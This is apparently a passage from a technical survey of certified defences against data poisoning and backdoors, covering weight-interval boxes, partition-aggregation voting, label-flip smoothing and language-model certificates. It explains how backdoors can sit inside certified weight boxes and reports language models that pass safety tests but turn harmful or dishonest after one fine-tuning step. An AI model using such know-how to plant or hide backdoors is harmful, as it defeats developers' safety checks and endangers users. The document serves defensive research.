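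Other researchers have studied forgetting throughout larger models, but with weaker guarantees. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, used measurements from the start of fine-tuning to bound the probability that a language model would forget each protected fact. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. A simplified bound failed in 14 of 112 conditions. The complete bound held in all 112, but it certified only facts whose sensitivity to training changed little during the run. Each bound applies to a single run, so it doesn't cover every dataset an adversary might supply.

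### Attacks that stay inside the box

As the earlier two-weight model showed, a valid box can contain a backdoor. The model's score is w₁x + w₂t, and a property that covers only inputs without the trigger (t = 0) does not limit w₂. If poisoning moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 5), clamping them to the box can therefore leave the backdoor unchanged.

Maximising the box makes this worse. Widening the range of a weight that clean examples never use doesn't affect performance on those examples, so the search gives the most room to the weights in which a poisoner can hide a trigger. The tendency to widen the ranges of weights with little effect on the output, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues noticed, is therefore a security problem as well as an obstacle to learning.

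Small weight changes can be enough to add a backdoor. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg and Goel (2020) limited how far each weight could move and still found backdoored versions of image and language models. They changed the weights directly, but *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) reports that training a clean model on backdoored data also tends to end near the starting weights. Neither study tested certified boxes, so it is unknown how often these backdoored weights fall inside one.

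An older defence limits the size of each update. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a server that scales down any update larger than a set limit. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) found that a single limit for all participants failed in a network without a server, because a high limit let malicious updates through and a low one slowed honest learning. A certified box replaces this arbitrary limit with one derived from the model's behaviour, but it covers only the behaviour in the specification.

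Average accuracy is a weak specification against targeted attacks. If the ten digits are equally common, a model can misclassify every 7 and still be 90% accurate. A developer can require a minimum accuracy for each class, or run IBP on an important input to check that every model in the box classifies it correctly.

In reinforcement learning, a safety property can hold through an update while another ability declines. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied LIDs to agents in small grid worlds. It listed every state in which some action was dangerous and required the agent to choose a safe one, so it needed no correction for sampling. On a frozen lake with holes, agents that learned a second map without constraints then avoided the holes on the first map in only 10% of episodes, compared with 60% with EWC and 100% with clamping after every step. Agents mastered the second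 map under all three methods. In another game, agents had to collect good apples and avoid poisonous ones. After the update, the certified agents still avoided every poisonous apple on the first map, but their reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same reward as agents updated without constraints. CertAlign, a later method by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, also certifies that the agent keeps its original behaviour.

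The guarantee does not cover the new task, so a poisoner can teach the model anything on that task that the box permits. They can also try to stop the model from learning anything else. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious dataset could in theory use up all the remaining room in InterContiNet's nested boxes. The same could happen with intersecting LIDs if the developer computes a new box from poisoned data and requires later updates to stay inside it.

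### Trusting the starting point

If the starting model has a backdoor that the specification omits, the box is built around the backdoored weights, and projecting updates back into the box may prevent later training from removing the backdoor. If the specification contains wrong labels, the box preserves the wrong answers, and training on clean data can't correct them because the weights must stay inside the box.

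If the amount of corruption in the certification sample is known, the accuracy guarantee can be lowered to account for it. If an adversary may have replaced up to 40 of the 2,000 test examples, the certified accuracy on the clean sample is at most 2 percentage points lower than measured. The guarantee in the earlier example then falls from 86.6% to 84.6%, provided that the adversary didn't also influence the choice of box.

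A model can pass ordinary tests even when nearby weights are unsafe. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained language models that passed standard tests for safety, privacy and honesty. After one gradient step on harmless data, the models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have unlearned, and gave dishonest answers. A valid box for these properties would have to exclude the weights reached by that step, but nobody has computed such a box for a whole language model.

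The developer must also be sure that the projection takes place. If someone else does the fine-tuning and returns the weights, the developer can check them with two comparisons per weight. If the weights are secret, the developer needs proof that they are inside Ĥ. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes certificates that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways, such as by a change of limited size. These certificates would help if every permitted change kept the weights inside Ĥ.

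### When a safe-weight set limits a poisoner

A safe-weight set guarantees its property against a poisoner exactly when it contains every parameter vector that the poisoner can make training return. Projection ensures this by changing the training map, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that safe weights alone can't certify a given training procedure. Ĥ is then the outer bound V, and no dataset can raise an attack objective J above its largest value on Ĥ. That value is low only for harms that the specification rules out. For example, it is at most δ when J is the error on the old task, but it may be 100% when J is the success rate of a trigger that the specification doesn't list.

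The projection also has to cover everything in the model that depends on the new data. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales a network's internal values using running averages from training. Poisoned data can shift these averages even if every weight stays in its interval. Wołczyk and colleagues leave batch normalisation out of their networks for this reason, and suggest that freezing the averages after the first task could solve the problem.

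Combining projection with an analysis of training can rule out attacks that neither rules out alone. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (1, 0) and trains for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100, clipping each gradient entry to between −1 and 1. An adversary may replace one example per batch. Clean examples have t = 0 and never move w₂, so only the replaced example can change w₂, by at most 0.0001 per step, and w₂ ends between −0.1 and 0.1. AGT gives this bound exactly, but its interval for w₁ widens at every step and includes negative values after about 470 steps. Clamping w₁ to between 0.5 and 1.5 after every step keeps it larger than |w₂|, so the trigger can't change the sign of the score and the backdoor fails.

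## Poisoning guarantees that do not bound parameters

Bounding every weight first may seem unnecessary, since people who use a model see only its predictions. A poisoning guarantee has to cover every dataset in T(D), but it can do so by reasoning about predictions directly.

Very different weights can give identical predictions. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x).

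With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the output is x. Swapping the units gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the output is still x. The smallest box that contains both weight vectors lets every weight range from −1 to 1, so it also contains w = (1, −1) with v = (−1, 1). Those weights output −x, which has the wrong sign for every nonzero x. A box can therefore fail the safety check even if all reachable models behave identically. A layer of 50 hidden units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, although training runs that start from the same seed are unlikely to end up with their units exactly swapped.

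### Counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one sub-model on each. The sub-models vote on every input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. Each example belongs to only one part, so inserting or deleting an example changes at most one vote.

This works only if each example is assigned to a part based on the example alone. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) assigns examples using a hash, a fixed function that turns each example into a number. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values. DPA also sorts each part before training and fixes the random seed, so reordering the data has no effect. An Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) certificate, by contrast, can fail if deleting one example moves later examples into different batches.

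If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the prediction withstands

n = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions in the whole dataset, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 sub-models classify a digit. Sixty vote for 7, thirty for 1 and ten for other digits, and ties go to the smaller digit. The adversary does best by turning votes for 7 into votes for 1, since each such change narrows the gap by two. After 14 changes the count is 46 to 44, and 7 still wins. After 15 it is 45 to 45, and 1 wins the tie. The formula gives ⌊29/2⌋ = 14. Replacing an example takes a deletion and an insertion, which may affect different parts, so the certificate covers only seven replacements.

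The proof assumes nothing about each sub-model's training except that it is deterministic, so the sub-models can be deep networks trained for any length of time.

If the adversary can change only labels, every sub-model can learn features from all the inputs, while using only the labels in its own part. In this version, the inputs alone determine the parts, so a flipped label counts as one change. The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The median certificate is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

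| Data and attack | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Digits, label flips | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| Photographs, insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
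| Photographs, label flips | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With k sub-models, the certificate can never exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee requires many sub-models, each trained on little data. With 3,000 sub-models, each trains on about 20 digits and is right half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples, and the guarantee against insertions nearly disappears.

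The need for data may be common to all poisoning defences, not just this method. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes m clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/m poisoned ones. If that is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refines the scheme by using each example in several sub-models. Changing one example can then affect several votes, but only those of a known group of sub-models, and a more careful count gives larger certificates. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to graphs, where the adversary may add or remove links. It assigns each link to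 a part using the features of the two nodes it joins, so each link affects one sub-model.

### Certified text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) let the sub-models vote on every token and continue from the winning text. A certificate for the fifth token is valid only if the first four stay the same, so the certificate for a whole answer is the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

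Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, meaning that poisoning cannot change any token, from validity, meaning that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose that 60 of 100 sub-models vote for one token, 30 for another and none for a harmful one. Moving 16 votes from the leading token to the runner-up changes the winner. Making the harmful token win outright takes 31 votes, because moving 30 from the leading token only creates a three-way tie.

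The largest experiment used 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on 100 examples to call software tools. For the median test question, an adversary would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The model chose the right tool in 40% of tests before fine-tuning and the ensemble did so in 67%, so some certificates may protect wrong choices. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 because the copies ran one after another.

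Guarantees for open-ended answers are weaker. With 20 sub-models trained on human preferences, plain vote counting guaranteed that, on average, about the first six tokens would stay the same if one example were altered. With nine altered examples, this guarantee covered at most half a token, while the guarantee of validity covered eight to nine tokens. The ensemble also helped against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered. In one test, it reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

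These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the sub-models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Extending the certificates to pretraining would leave each sub-model with very little text. The attack by Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, and withstanding 250 insertions takes at least 500 sub-models, each pretrained on about 0.2% of the text.

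### Guarantees from added noise

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) defends against label flips by adding random flips. The defense returns the majority prediction that would result from training a huge number of models, flipping each label with probability q every time. A few adversarial flips barely change the distribution of labels that are already noisy, so they can overturn only a narrow majority.

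For two classes, let p be an upper limit on the chance that a model trained on noisy labels disagrees with the majority. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, give the number of adversarial flips that the majority withstands, counted over the whole dataset, as

log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))],

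rounded down. For p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, this is 19 flips. With q = 0.1 it is zero. More noise strengthens the certificate for a given p, but it also makes learning harder, which tends to raise p.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these models by using linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the effect of the noise directly. Their certificates are therefore deterministic. However, Levine and Feizi report that the method's accuracy on MNIST is below 60% even without an attack.

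Differentially private training adds noise during training. Under a privacy budget B, n changes in the dataset multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(nB). Suppose B = 0.1 and training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misclassifies a certain input. Ten changes can raise this chance to at most 2.7%, and 40 changes to at most 55%. With 47 or more changes, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

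This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that the maximal safe-weight set H contains R. Any one poisoned dataset succeeds for only a small share of the possible noise seeds, but for every seed there may be some dataset that succeeds. The guarantee therefore holds only if the adversary chooses the data without knowing the seed. AGT and DPA certificates hold even if the adversary knows it.

### Certificates for infinitely wide networks

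The neural tangent kernel makes it possible to predict the result of training a very wide network without following its weights. It measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights:

Q(x, x′) = E[∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)],

where E averages over random initial weights. For an infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss, the prediction for a test input x is the sign of

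α₁y₁Q(x, x₁) + … + α_N y_N Q(x, x_N).

The labels yᵢ are 1 or −1, and training gives each αᵢ a value between 0 and a constant C. This model is a support vector machine, a classical type of classifier. An analyst has to consider only one α per training example, however many weights the network has.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) formulates the search for the worst label flips as a mixed-integer linear program. The solution is exact for infinitely wide networks, but the method is practical for only a few hundred labelled examples. The paper applies it to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On a small graph of friendships in a karate club, a single flipped label reduced one model's accuracy by 50%. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam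 and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that covers altered inputs and backdoors but is not exact.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the exact method fast by choosing C so small that every αᵢ equals C, whatever the labels are. Each training example then contributes its label times a fixed weight, Q(x, xᵢ), to the prediction, and the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the predicted class. If five examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2, the total is 11. Flipping the label that contributes 5 lowers it to 1, and also flipping the one that contributes 4 lowers it to −7, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip. On CIFAR-10, the method certified some predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

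With high probability, the output of a network of finite width w differs from the kernel's output by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. The ratio ln(w)/√w is 0.22 at a width of 1,000 and still 0.014 at a width of a million. The certificate carries over to a real network, with high probability, only if the prediction's margin is larger than the bound.

### Using parameter bounds inside an ensemble

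Vote counting assumes that one changed example can swing a sub-model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with a certificate for each sub-model. Suppose that a problem has only two classes, 1 and 7, and that 1 wins ties. If eight of ten sub-models vote for 7 and two for 1, the adversary has to swing three votes, so plain counting certifies two label flips. If swinging the three most easily swayed sub-models takes 20, 30 and 45 flips, the adversary needs 95 and the certificate rises to 94.

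With strongly regularised kernel models on CIFAR-10, the median certificate fell from 219 flips with ten sub-models to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 sub-models to 82 with 1,200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that dividing the data into very many parts is unnecessary. But this depends on the kind of sub-model. With weak regularisation, more sub-models gave larger certificates, and Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 sub-models.

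For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used AGT to certify each sub-model, a combination Sosnin and colleagues had suggested. They increased the number of flips until the check failed. In a test with a few linear sub-models, this certified substantially higher accuracy than vote counting. Parameter bounds can therefore strengthen a guarantee about predictions, but repeating AGT for every budget was too slow for larger ensembles.

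### What each approach costs

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with label smoothing and DPA on MNIST under label flips. Every AGT batch contained the whole dataset, so all the budgets count flips per dataset. AGT certified higher accuracy than smoothing only for a small number of flips, and it never did better than DPA, which used 3,000 models. The results for the other methods came from their original papers, which used different features and models, so the comparison is between complete systems and doesn't isolate the certification methods.

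DPA has to store 3,000 models and run all of them for each prediction, while AGT analyses the training of one. At Levine and Feizi's figure of 0.16 minutes per model, training all 3,000 took about eight hours on a single graphics card, though many can train in parallel. Sosnin and colleagues add that, because DPA divides the data among its models, it may need thousands of times as much data as a single model. But AGT restricts how the model is trained, since useful bounds usually require large batches and few steps, and allowing for arbitrary insertions requires clipping. DPA's sub-models can train normally, which helps explain why vote-based certificates already cover fine-tuned language models while AGT has worked only for small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

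DPA can't show how robust an existing training procedure is, because it replaces that procedure. Its certificate gives no information about a single model trained on all the data.

Sosnin and colleagues also write that partitioning methods cannot reason about backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that they can, provided that the trigger does not work without poisoned data. The vote on an image with a trigger has its own certificate, which guarantees that clean training would have given the same class, so the backdoor fails if the trigger cannot fool the clean ensemble. This certificate covers each input as it arrives. To guarantee in advance that no trigger from a given set will work, a developer would also have to verify the sub-models over all inputs with those triggers. AGT can check this directly, but in the retinal-scan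 experiment its guarantee covered only very faint triggers.

Both approaches can reuse one training run for many test inputs. AGT's box can also be used for questions that come up later, such as how large the squared error could be or whether a whole region of inputs is safe. A vote gap shows only whether the winning class can change, and tighter vote certificates take more computation. The method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues needed about 5 seconds per photograph with 50 sub-models and almost two minutes with 500.

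Separate vote certificates allow for a different attack on each input, as AGT's averages over test inputs do. Ghitu and Wicker instead looked for the worst single attack on 100 prompts at once. With nine altered examples, this raised the share of prompts whose first token was certified not to turn harmful from 26–55%, depending on the model, to 93–99%.

### Covering every reachable model

A deterministic guarantee of a property P is true exactly when R lies inside H, so it must cover every reachable model. Bounding their weights is one sufficient way to do this, and DPA is another.

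DPA can be described as an outer bound V. The weights of all k sub-models can be joined into one long vector, with a block for each sub-model. After n insertions or deletions, at least k − n blocks keep exactly the values from clean training, and the others may hold any values. V is the set of all such vectors. It contains R, and if the vote gap is large enough, it lies inside H. No finite box contains V, because V limits how many blocks can change but not how far they move.

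DPA's guarantee still depends on knowing how the sub-models were trained. Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 trained sub-models vote for 7 and the other 1,000 vote for 1. If each learned from separate data, changing the result takes about 500 insertions or deletions. But the same weights could also have come from training every sub-model on the same data, and then one altered example might change every vote.

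Developers still need numerical limits on the weights to connect a poisoning guarantee to a certified safe-weight set Ĥ. If Ĥ is a box around an ordinary model, the developer has to show that poisoned training cannot move any weight past the box's edges, and a vote count doesn't measure how far the weights can move.
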